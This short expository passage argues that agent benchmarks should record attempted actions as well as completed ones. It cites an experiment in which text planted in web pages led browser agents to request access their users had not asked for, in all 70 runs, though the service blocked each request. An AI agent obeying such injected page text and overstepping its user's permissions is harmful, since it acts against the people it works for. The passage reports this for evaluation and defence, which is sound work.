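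Attempts are still worth recording, separately from completed actions. In one experiment in *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), web pages contained text that led browser agents to approve access their users hadn't asked for. When the service enforced the limit, the agent sent the forbidden request in all 70 runs, but none succeeded. A benchmark that recorded only completed actions would not have shown how easily the pages could steer the agent, which matters if someone connects it to a service with weaker checks.
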